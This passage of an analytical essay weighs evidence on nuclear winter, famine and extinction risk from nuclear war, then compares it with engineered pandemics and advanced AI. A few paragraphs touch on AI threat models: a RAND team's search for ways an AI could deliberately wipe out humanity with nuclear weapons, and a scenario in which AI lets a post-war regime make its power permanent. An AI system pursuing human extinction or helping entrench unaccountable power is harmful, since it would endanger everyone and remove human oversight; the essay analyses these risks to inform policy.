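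| Factor | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Detonations in cities | 100 | 20 |
| Area burned by each | 11.65 km² | 11.65 km² |
| Fuel per square metre | 160 kg | 10 kg |
| Fraction of fuel burned | 100% | 50% |
| Soot per kg of fuel burned | 20 g | 7.68 g |
| Fraction reaching the stratosphere | 80% | 6% |
| **Soot in the stratosphere** | **3.0 Tg** | **0.0005 Tg** |

In the high case, 100 fires the size of Hiroshima's burn 1,165 square kilometres containing 186 Tg of fuel. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, the fires produce 3.7 Tg of soot, and 80 per cent of that is 3.0 Tg.

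A tenfold change in any factor changes the result tenfold. If cities held 16 kilograms of fuel per square metre instead of 160, the estimate would fall from 3.0 Tg to 0.3 Tg. One detailed survey put American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, so the lower fuel load is realistic for some places.

The high case has about 5,500 times as much soot as the low case, although no single factor differs by more than 16 times. The low case uses a low value at nearly every step, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. But they are not fully independent, because a city with less fuel burns less fiercely, and a weaker fire does not lift its smoke as high.

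Fuel is therefore especially important. With enough of it, many small fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in air from all sides and sends up a powerful column of smoke. The usual criteria for a firestorm are at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. Hamburg, where British bombing caused a firestorm in 1943, had roughly 150 to 200 kilograms per square metre. Hiroshima had an estimated 39, and the minimum comes from that estimate, so it rests largely on one observation. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces a 1979 study for Congress, mentions that some experts already thought American and Soviet cities held too little fuel for a firestorm.

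Many researchers estimate how much fuel a city contains from its population, assuming 11 tonnes of flammable material per person. A survey of Washington, DC found from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes per person, depending on land use. If the other high-case values stay the same, putting 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, a standard figure for a South Asian war, would take about 270 kilograms of fuel per square metre. At 11 tonnes per person, that means about 24,000 people per square kilometre in every burned area. Parts of Karachi and Mumbai are that crowded, but many likely targets are not.

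How much soot each kilogram of fuel produces is also uncertain. The high value of 20 grams is 2.6 times the average measured in burning buildings and about 40 times the average in forest fires, though burning oil can produce more than 50 grams. Nearly all the measurements for buildings come from small experimental fires. In the 1980s SCOPE's *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust*, part of an international study of nuclear war, questioned whether results from small fires apply to mass fires, and nobody has been able to check.

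### The Los Alamos challenge

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published the most serious challenge to these estimates. They simulated 100 detonations in India and Pakistan with a detailed fire model and found little effect on the climate. They argued that cities there are built largely of concrete, and assumed about 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre.

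In the version Reisner's team ran without rubble, which burned more fiercely, the fires produced 3.69 Tg of soot, fairly close to the standard 5 Tg. But the National Academies point out that the team assumed all the carbon in the burned fuel would turn into soot, equivalent to 1,000 grams per kilogram. That is 50 times the value Toon and colleagues use, so a very high soot yield made up for a very low fuel load. With measured yields, the effect on the climate would probably have been too small to distinguish from natural variation. Even with the exaggerated yield, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it.

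Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with little to burn, rather than a dense city centre, and had simulated only 40 minutes of fire. The Hamburg firestorm burned for five or six hours. The Los Alamos team then tried heavier fuel loads. At 726 kilograms per square metre, their model did produce a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but only about 6 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere.

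Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 simulations that the effect on global climate depended on how much fuel there was to burn. Their main case assumed 160 kilograms per square metre. When they used the Los Alamos figure of about 10 kilograms, the soot stayed low in the atmosphere, rain quickly removed it, and the effect on global climate disappeared.

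The best evidence on the other side comes from wildfires. In August 2017 a forest fire in British Columbia sent smoke up to about 12 kilometres. Coupe and colleagues report that sunlight warmed the smoky air by about 7°C, which lifted it above 20 kilometres within a few weeks. Smoke from burning cities would absorb sunlight more strongly because it would contain more black carbon, which made up only a few per cent of the wildfire smoke. This is good evidence that soot can climb once it reaches 12 kilometres, but it doesn't show that fires in a concrete city would lift large amounts to that height. Models of rising smoke can't yet settle the question either because, according to the National Academies, most of them leave out moisture and clouds, which can carry smoke higher or wash it out.

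Ross notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories mostly don't. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing the danger down, because severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating. In the 1980s the physicist Edward Teller, of Livermore, made the opposite complaint and called Sagan a "propagandizer". Such motives may explain which questions each group asks, but a survey of Lahore's buildings would be more useful for estimating how much fuel the city contains.

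### How much the planet would cool

Scientists broadly agree that the planet would cool if large amounts of soot reached the stratosphere. In the most detailed study of a US–Russian war, Coupe and colleagues simulated the use of 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each on urban areas. They rounded an earlier estimate of 180 Tg of soot down to 150 Tg to allow for more rain.

For three years, less than 40 per cent of the usual sunlight reached the ground. A year after the war, the world was 9.5°C colder on average, compared with about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age. Summer temperatures stayed below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Sunlight took about ten years to recover, and temperatures took longer because the oceans had cooled and sea ice had spread.

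A 2007 simulation of the same war gave similar results even though it treated soot more crudely. In the newer model, soot particles stick together, grow and fall faster, so the amount in the air drops to about 37 per cent in 3.5 years instead of 4.6. Both simulations began with 150 Tg of soot already about 9 to 14 kilometres up, so their agreement supports the estimates of what that much soot would do to the climate, but not the assumption that a war would put it there.

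The simulated war is also very large. It uses 4,400 warheads, but the United States and Russia have only about 3,600 deployed between them, so some would have to come from storage. Using nearly all of them on cities would mean ignoring most military targets. These assumptions explain how the war could produce twice as much soot as TTAPS estimated in 1983, when arsenals were several times larger.

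### From cooling to famine

Xia and colleagues simulated how soot loads from 5 to 150 Tg would affect maize, rice, wheat, soybeans and ocean fish. They then estimated how many people each country could feed from its own production in the second year after the war.

| Weapons on cities | Soot | Peak cooling over cropland | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kt | 5 Tg | 1.5°C | 27 million | 255 million |
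| 250 of 15 kt | 16 Tg | – | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kt | 27 Tg | – | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kt | 37 Tg | – | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kt | 47 Tg | – | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kt | 150 Tg | 14.8°C | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last two columns overlap a little, because the famine calculation doesn't subtract people the weapons have already killed. It also uses the population of 2010, when the countries covered had 6.7 billion people. The largest famine would leave 80 per cent of them without food. If harvests have grown only as fast as population since then, the same share today would be 6.6 billion people.

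A roughly tenfold increase in soot, from 5 to 47 Tg, raises estimated famine deaths almost tenfold. Above 47 Tg, deaths rise more slowly because most people are already without food. A tenfold error in estimating a city's fuel load could therefore change the estimate from about 250 million famine deaths to 2.5 billion.

News reports often cite the study's finding that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people. Killing that many would take at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, detonated on cities. That is about 70 per cent of the roughly 360 warheads the two countries now have, and the yields are well above the 20 kilotons the National Academies assume for such a war. The 47 Tg case involves 500 weapons, which is more than the two countries have.

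The assumptions about food are just as important:

- **Trade.** All international trade in food stops. Even with no war and normal harvests, this would leave about 5 per cent of people, or 350 million, without enough food grown in their own country.
- **Livestock.** People eat half the grain that farmers would normally feed to animals, and the rest still goes to animals.
- **Sharing.** Within each country, as many people as possible get 1,911 calories a day and everyone else gets nothing. This keeps the number of deaths as low as the supply allows.
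- **Storage.** People use up all stored food in the first year.
- **Adaptation.** Farmers don't switch to hardier crops, move to warmer land or build greenhouses, and nobody produces food from seaweed, mushrooms or bacteria on a large scale.

The 255 million deaths in the smallest war result mainly from the loss of trade. The number is lower than the 350 million calculated without a war only because people also eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. In the United States, eating that grain would by itself more than make up for the poorer harvest. If trade continued, a 5 Tg war might cause high prices and severe hunger in poor countries without famine on this scale.

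Sharing food could matter even in much larger wars. At 47 Tg, crop production falls by up to half, but Xia and colleagues calculate that everyone could still be fed if people ate all the grain grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally worldwide. Starvation deaths from the same harvest could therefore range from zero to 2.5 billion. Perfect sharing is very unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 despite ample harvests. But a complete halt to trade is also an extreme assumption, since Australia, for example, would probably have wheat to sell.

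If a war put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, neither sharing food nor eating the grain now fed to livestock would prevent mass starvation. Crop production would fall by about 90 per cent within four years, and food supplies in the United States, Russia and China would fall by about 99 per cent in the second year. Ending all household food waste would save only 260 million of the 5.3 billion people who would otherwise starve. Survival would depend largely on foods that need little sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes diets that such foods could provide after a 150 Tg war, but whether people could produce them would depend on how much industry, energy supply and trade survived.

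Some omissions make the famine estimates too low. Xia and colleagues assume that farmers still have fuel, fertiliser, irrigation water and working machines, and they ignore radioactive contamination. They also leave out damage from the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground because hot soot would destroy part of the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a 5 Tg war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, spread over about a century. These deaths would be few compared with those from a famine, but ultraviolet damage to crops could matter much more.

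*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, compares the famine estimates with the Los Alamos results and says nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

### What the National Academies concluded

Congress asked for an official review of this research in 2021, and the Academies published it on 25 June 2025. The committee reviewed other people's studies but did no modelling of its own, so it produced no estimate of soot, cooling or deaths. It did set out four wars for others to model:

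- 2,000 warheads between the United States and Russia, 400 of them in or near cities
- 400 warheads between the United States and China, 180 of them in or near cities
- 150 warheads between India and Pakistan, 20 of them in or near cities
- a single warhead exploded away from any city, to demonstrate resolve

These wars are smaller than those in most earlier studies because the National Academies assume that each country would use about half its available weapons. The rest would be in reserve or under repair, or would fail or be destroyed before launch. The Academies also expect most warheads to hit military targets outside cities.

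The US–Russian war would put 400 warheads on urban areas, compared with 4,400 in the 150 Tg simulation. If each produced as much soot as in that simulation, the total would be about 14 Tg. But some of the 400 are larger, and if burned area grew in proportion to explosive power, the total would be about 30 Tg. Xia and colleagues estimate that similar amounts of soot would leave about 0.9 to 1.6 billion people without food. This use of their figures is rough, because it ignores fires outside cities and accepts the high assumptions about fuel and smoke. Still, choosing different targets alone could cut the usual headline death toll by more than two-thirds.

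The committee's assumption about targets is uncertain because many command centres, ports and airfields are in or near cities, and a losing government might attack cities deliberately. The National Academies say the number of warheads in each case could be less than half or more than double the figure they give.

Congress did not ask the committee to study fallout, although 1,080 of the 2,000 warheads in the review's largest war scenario explode at or near the surface, where they would produce the most fallout. Fallout could be one of the main causes of death in a war aimed mainly at silos and bases, so anyone using the review to estimate total deaths needs a separate estimate of deaths from fallout.

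The committee's main conclusion is that uncertainty accumulates from one step of the estimate to the next. Suppose each of five steps has an estimate that could be three times too high or too low. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the final result would typically be off by a factor of up to about 12. If all five estimates were three times too high, or all three times too low, it would be off by a factor of 243. The National Academies consider the climate step relatively well understood, but they are much less confident about how governments would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond.

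The review committee doesn't say which side is right about nuclear winter, but it criticises common practice, including the assumption that every detonation would start a mass fire, which it calls unlikely. Committee members said at the launch that larger wars would probably put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, and that whether smaller wars would do so depends on the circumstances, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

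The committee recommends mapping urban fuel better, measuring soot from building fires, and having several research teams simulate the same war with their own models. Climate scientists already compare models this way. Comparing nuclear winter models would show whether two teams disagree because of their fire models or because one assumed 16 times as much fuel. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

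### Failures that climate models leave out

Even a war that barely changed the climate could kill people far from any explosion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), by Nick Ritchie of the University of York, examines how damage could spread through food, water, energy, trade, finance and government systems. These systems depend closely on one another and are generally built for efficiency, with little spare capacity, so a failure in one can cause failures in others.

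Even if a regional war put no soot into the stratosphere, it could close several large ports and make insurers refuse to cover ships. A country that imports its wheat might then have the money to buy more but no way to get it. If it also lost fuel imports, power cuts could stop its water pumps, and hospitals would have to treat waterborne disease without reliable electricity. Its government might be able to manage any one of these problems, but not all of them at once.

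Ritchie argues that such failures could follow even a "limited" nuclear exchange, and that governments should prepare for them as well as try to prevent war. The argument is hard to test because no modern economy has lost several major cities in a day. Supply chains recovered from the COVID-19 pandemic within a few years, but the pandemic left ports, power stations and farmland intact. A nuclear war would destroy some of them and could leave others without fertiliser or spare parts.

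The famine estimates include only one such failure. They assume that all food trade stops, which probably exaggerates the effect of smaller wars on trade, and they leave out the loss of fuel, fertiliser, clean water and medical care. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has published a chapter arguing that assessments have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that nobody can yet assess all its effects together.

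### Putting a number on the deaths

An assessor who needs a single figure can calculate expected deaths by multiplying the deaths in each outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. The war with 4,400 weapons would kill about 360 million people directly. If the assessor sees only a 10 per cent chance that the soot, cooling and loss of trade would be as bad as Xia and colleagues assume, and expects no famine otherwise, famine would still add 530 million expected deaths, more than the explosions. Famine would add fewer than the explosions only if its probability were below about 7 per cent, and the present evidence on fuel and smoke doesn't justify confidence that it is that low.

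The expected death toll in this example is about 900 million, but the actual war would kill either about 360 million people or more than five billion. A government that saw only the average would not know to prepare for a famine.

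## Judging whether nuclear war could end humanity or civilisation

Even in the worst famine that Xia and colleagues simulated, about a fifth of humanity would have enough to eat. That would be up to 1.7 billion people today, about as many as were alive in 1900. A war that caused such a famine would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors also died out, if their descendants never rebuilt an advanced civilisation, or if it led to a much worse political order that lasted indefinitely. It could also make another catastrophe more likely, such as a pandemic that the survivors couldn't control.

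Most published estimates concern extinction, which is the easiest of these outcomes to define. It is probably also the least likely.

### What would have to fail for everyone to die

The explosions alone could not kill everyone. According to *Nuclear weapons*, a problem profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, an 800-kiloton warhead would kill nearly everyone within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. Destroying every urban area in the world would take about 175,000 such warheads, but the world has only about 12,200 warheads, most of them smaller. In addition, 45 per cent of people live outside urban areas.

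Fallout would spread further. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020), one of the few detailed studies of the question, starts from a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would put lethal fallout over about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now total about 2,500 megatons, which would cut the share to roughly 7.5 per cent. Billions of people could live in that area, because 95 per cent of people live on a tenth of the world's land, but most of the planet would remain habitable. Nuclear reactors could also melt down if their cooling failed, though Australia, for example, has only one.

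Nuclear winter is a more plausible cause of extinction because it would affect food supplies everywhere. But for humanity to die out, several sources of food would have to fail together, and farming would have to stop across the Southern Hemisphere as well as the Northern. In the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the north by 10 to 30°C and the south by 5 to 10°C. She expects some farming to remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in South America and central Africa. Xia and colleagues project that Australia's main crops and fisheries would produce 24 per cent more than usual in the second year after a 150 Tg war.

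Fishing would also have to fail, and stored food would have to run out before people found replacements. Everyone who tried to grow seaweed, mushrooms or other foods that need little light would have to fail. These failures would have to continue until the last survivors died, even though sunlight would recover within about ten years.

A country could suffer terribly without coming close to dying out. 80,000 Hours cites a study which found that New Zealand could probably grow more than enough food in a nuclear winter. But New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, so its tractors and lorries would soon stop unless it made fuel itself, for example from crops. Many people might then starve, but humanity would die out only if such shortages killed everyone in every country.

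Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reached a similar conclusion after looking for ways an AI system could deliberately wipe out humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he writes that even using every warhead would most likely leave survivors. Burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. Vermeer's team assumed an attacker that wanted extinction, whereas real war planners want to defeat an enemy and would therefore leave many more places alone.

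### Survivors after a collapse

Rodriguez examines three catastrophes and judges whether each would cause extinction within about a generation.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same but worse, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

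The survivors would inherit food, fuel, tools and medicine. Rodriguez estimates that these supplies would support billions of people for a year at most, but could last a smaller population a decade or more. She expects people to fight over them until few enough are left for the supplies to last. During this "grace period", survivors could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people probably already live by subsistence farming. Repopulating the planet would take only 100 to 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes.

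Survivors would also live in many separate places. If each of *n* groups has an independent probability *q* of dying out, the chance that all of them do is *q*ⁿ. Suppose 8 million survivors form 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then about 1 in 3,000. If they form 80 groups of 100,000 instead, it rises to 45 per cent, but Rodriguez doubts that groups that large would be so likely to die out.

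This argument depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as she acknowledges. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of something that kills every group, such as a lethal epidemic or a winter much longer than the models predict. Then the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are.

Some history also counts against her optimism. Fit, well-supplied European explorers starved in places where local people lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to find food there. Rodriguez found most of this missing knowledge in a modern survival handbook, and many survivors would already be farmers. However, farmers know how to grow food in a particular climate, and a nuclear winter would change that climate.

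Her conclusions are tentative. She reports spending two to three hours on whether survivors could farm after a nuclear winter, and about as long on radiation. She also leaves out extinction from a second catastrophe or after centuries of stagnation, so "very unlikely" applies only to extinction that follows directly. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to the climate.

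### "Not an existential risk"

Scouras is more confident that humanity would survive. He calls nuclear war a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, because he sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". He points to a series of extinction fears that later research weakened. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, until their calculations showed this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s, people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. In the 1970s, the main fear was the destruction of the ozone layer. Nuclear winter came next, and Scouras thinks few scientists consider it an extinction threat. He suspects some campaigners talk about extinction because it seems to make a stronger case for disarmament.

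This history is good evidence that early fears are often exaggerated, but it also shows that scientists can miss important effects for a long time. Before the bombing of Japan, they did not expect fallout to be a major problem, and they did not publish the first climate model of nuclear winter until 38 years after the bombing. Saying there is "no credible scenario" for extinction is therefore too strong, although extinction looks very unlikely.

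Scouras uses "existential" to mean only extinction. He accepts that a nuclear war could set civilisation back centuries, and his argument doesn't rule out a permanent collapse.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

Rodriguez is fairly optimistic about recovery too. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) presents her view that as few as 300 people could restore the population, and that the odds of rebuilding are better than people tend to expect. 80,000 Hours thinks she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, which indicates how small the field is.

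Restoring the population could take a very long time. A population of 300 growing by 1 per cent a year would take about 1,500 years to reach a billion. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would take about 15,000. Even a large population might not have industry.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge is pessimistic about recovery. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023), a guide for donors, describes his objection to the idea that a fallen civilisation would simply go through the same stages of history again. Belfield compares modern civilisation to someone at the top of a "rungless ladder". Earlier societies had only a short distance to fall, but a modern one might lose knowledge and resources it needed to recover. For example, the first industrial economies burned easily reached coal, and people have already used much of it.

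Survivors would have books, refined metal and working machines left by an industrial society, which the first countries to industrialise did not have. A nuclear war would also probably leave whole countries intact, especially in the southern hemisphere. Civilisation would collapse everywhere only if the loss of fuel, spare parts and trade brought down even countries that could feed themselves. That could happen, but the collapse would also have to be permanent to end civilisation. No global industrial economy has ever collapsed, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of recovery. Permanent collapse seems more likely than extinction but still unlikely, even after a very large war.

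### Multiplying the steps

An assessor can break the risk of extinction into steps and multiply their conditional probabilities. Suppose that over the next century the chance of a nuclear war is 0.4, the chance that it becomes a large exchange is 0.3, the chance that a large exchange causes an extreme winter is 0.2, and the chance that such a winter kills everyone is 0.01:

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00024, or about 1 in 4,200

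The numbers are illustrative, although 80,000 Hours also puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20 to 50 per cent. Changing the last factor to one in a million lowers the risk ten-thousandfold, to about 1 in 42 million, whereas doubling all three of the other factors would raise it only eightfold. People who broadly agree about war and climate can therefore reach very different estimates of the risk of extinction.

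Luke Oman, a co-author of the 2007 study that simulated a war producing 150 Tg of soot, put the chance of human extinction from such a war at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He couldn't think of anyone who would give a higher figure. Using his range as the last factor in the chain gives a risk of between 1 in 420,000 and 1 in 4.2 million.

The same calculation can be used to estimate the risk of permanent collapse. If 5 per cent of extreme winters caused such a collapse, the risk would be about 1 in 830 over the century, five times the first figure for extinction.

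### An estimate of 1 in 170 billion a year

The lowest estimate that 80,000 Hours lists is Vasco Grilo's, from the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. He puts the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about 1 in 170 billion. He begins with three steps:

1. The chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war is 1.31 per cent a year. This comes from a forecast on the website Metaculus, which gave a 29 per cent chance of it happening before 2050.
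2. If that happens, there is a 4.22 per cent chance that the world can't produce enough food for everyone. Grilo simulated a million possible wars and counted those that put more than about 84 Tg of soot into the stratosphere.
3. If the world can't produce enough food, the chance of extinction is one in a million. Grilo chose this figure because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

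Multiplying these gives 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Grilo separately uses the death tolls of past wars to estimate that the chance of any war causing extinction is 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. He then takes the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product) to get 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year.

Much of this depends on fitted distributions, which are mathematical curves matched to a few known values and then used to estimate probabilities for values nobody has observed. Grilo bases his curve for soot on two estimates of how much soot a given explosive power would produce, one of which is 68 times the other. He fits other curves to forecasts of how many weapons a war would involve and how many would hit cities.

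The curves fitted to past wars have to be extrapolated even further, because no war on record has killed more than a few per cent of humanity. Grilo combined 111 models of these wars to estimate the annual risk of extinction. Another analysis, which used a common curve called the Pareto distribution, put that risk at 0.01 per cent a year, more than a billion times Grilo's estimate. The data can't show which curve gives the right probability for a war that kills everyone.

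The third step is the weakest. It uses one in a million, which is roughly the chance that a typical mammal species dies out in an ordinary year, but it should use the chance that humans die out during a global famine. Grilo replies that humans would be comparable to other mammals only if they were short of food, but this judgement isn't based on data. If the chance of extinction during such a famine were 1 per cent, his three steps would give about 0.055 per cent over a century, a fairly ordinary estimate.

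The geometric mean is also closer to the lower of the two figures than their ordinary average is. If an assessor thought each figure was equally likely to be right, the expected risk would be the ordinary average, which is 47 times higher than Grilo's result.

Other critics said that the chance of the model being wrong is much higher than 1 in 170 billion. One compared it to models from before the 2008 financial crisis, which made the mortgage defaults that followed look practically impossible. If an assessor is 99.9 per cent sure that Grilo is right but sees a 0.1 per cent chance that the true risk is one in a million a year, the expected risk is about one in a billion a year, 170 times his figure.

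Grilo answers that unknown factors could lower the risk as well as raise it, and that he chose one in a million partly to allow for them. But the true risk could easily be much higher than an estimate this close to zero, and can't be much lower in absolute terms. The figure itself deserves almost no weight, though his calculation is a useful challenge to anyone who puts extinction at 1 per cent a century without explaining how the last survivors would die.

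### The range from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours reports that estimates of existential risk from nuclear war over the next century range from 0.005 to 1 per cent, and its own guess is 0.01 per cent. Grilo's figure comes to about 1 in 1.7 billion over a century, so even the lowest estimate in that range is some 84,000 times higher. Part of the gap is due to definitions, since Grilo counts only extinction, while some estimates in the range also include permanent collapse and other lasting harm.

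The range is a rough spread of published opinions, including those of the philosopher Toby Ord and of participants in a forecasting tournament, not a statistical interval. The profile's table includes figures outside it. Two estimates from 2018, by David Denkenberger and Anders Sandberg, are 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year, which would amount to 26 and 10 per cent over a century. But they cover any lasting loss of humanity's potential, including losses too small to count as existential. 80,000 Hours thinks the estimates in its table tend to be too high because they exaggerate the danger from nuclear winter.

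Its guess of 0.01 per cent, combined with a 20 to 50 per cent chance of war, implies that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes. That seems high for extinction alone, given Oman's figures, but it could be too low if a war's political effects can be permanent.

### A war during the development of advanced AI

The philosopher William MacAskill has said that, in the very long run, a nuclear war's effect on the world's values could plausibly matter more than the chance that it causes extinction. Suppose a war between Russia and the United States and its allies destroys both sides' cities and industry while companies and governments are developing advanced AI. The war might wreck the supply chains for advanced chips, and a country that stayed out of it, perhaps China, might come to dominate both world politics and AI. If its rulers then used AI to make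 their power permanent, one small group's values could shape the whole future.

The direct damage would be enough for this argument to hold, so it doesn't depend on the disputed assumptions about soot. There are also reasons to expect the post-war world to be less free. Scouras doubts that the United States could keep functioning as a constitutional republic after even a fairly limited nuclear attack. 80,000 Hours notes that governments' emergency plans tend to be less democratic than their normal systems. Belfield argues that the present world may be unusually peaceful and liberal, so starting again would probably produce something worse.

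The hardest part to establish is that a post-war dictatorship would be permanent. Past dictatorships have ended because rulers died, soldiers mutinied, citizens revolted or other countries defeated them. A government might avoid most of these threats if it had no serious foreign rivals and had AI that could run its police and army without human cooperation. Without such AI, the dictatorship would probably end eventually.

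A nuclear war could also make other catastrophes more likely. Governments might release secret biological weapons when the war had already destroyed the hospitals and laboratories needed to contain an outbreak. Ruhl worries that states might later adopt biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones. But he doubts that a single nuclear attack would end restraint on other weapons, since Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s did not lead to widespread use elsewhere. Survivors might become more cautious, though, and slower technological progress would give them more time to prepare for new dangers.

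These effects are very hard to quantify because they could go either way. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert's forecast works out at about a 2.4 per cent chance per decade that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people. Suppose half of such wars would change who leads in AI, and 5 per cent of those changes would cause a permanent dictatorship that the world would otherwise have avoided. The risk over the decade would be 0.06 per cent, or about 1 in 1,700, which is more than twice the illustrative risk of extinction for a century. But if another 4 per cent of the changes would prevent a permanent dictatorship, the net risk falls to about 1 in 8,300. If 6 per cent would prevent one, nuclear war would make permanent dictatorship less likely overall.

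Nobody has data for either percentage, and published guesses differ widely. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile put the indirect existential risk at around ten times the direct risk, while the current version's guess is that the indirect risk is no larger than the direct risk. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war leads to permanent control through AI were below 1 in 100 million this century. An assessor can reasonably leave political effects out of the total, but should then describe the total as the risk of extinction or permanent collapse and list the political effects separately.

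## Comparing nuclear war with engineered pandemics and advanced AI

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from advanced AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Nuclear war comes much closer to the other two, and ranks first on some estimates, when the dangers are compared by how many people they are likely to kill.

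### Existential risk and expected deaths

Ord's figure for nuclear war is low mainly because he thinks humanity would probably recover from one. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent over the century. Together, the two estimates imply that only about one such war in 50 would be an existential catastrophe. For AI, he estimates a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120, and a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives.

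An assessor can turn these estimates into expected deaths by assuming that a full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion people, as Shulman and Thornley assume, and that an existential catastrophe from AI or a pandemic would kill all 8.3 billion.

| Measure, using Ord's estimates | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
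| Expected deaths per year | 2.5 million | 2.8 million | 8.3 million |

AI's lead over nuclear war shrinks from a hundredfold to about threefold, and the lead of pandemics almost disappears. The pandemic figure is too low, because it leaves out pandemics that would kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. The AI figure may be too high, because an existential catastrophe from AI might kill nobody. For example, people could permanently lose influence over their future while staying alive and even prosperous, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out.

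Someone who distrusts Ord's numbers can start from nuclear war instead. Suppose the chance of war is 0.5 per cent a year, one war in ten causes a global famine, and such a famine kills two billion people:

0.005 × 0.1 × 2 billion = 1 million expected deaths a year

That is slightly fewer than the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. AI would match the nuclear figure through extinction alone if it had about a 1.2 per cent chance of killing everyone over a century. AI specialists often put the chance higher, and professional forecasters often put it lower. The two groups could therefore agree fully about nuclear war and still disagree about which danger is worse.

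### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about all three dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a population below 5,000.

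Because the institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, which pays people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast. It also gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. It asked about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, and kept them out of the team discussions for fear that participants would work out something dangerous.

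The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the AI figures come from the institute's summary of the AI results. The specialists' figure for pathogens comes from a companion article by Bridget Williams, and the totals come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. "Specialists" means experts on the danger in that row, except in the last row, where it means experts in all the fields.

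| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | – | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

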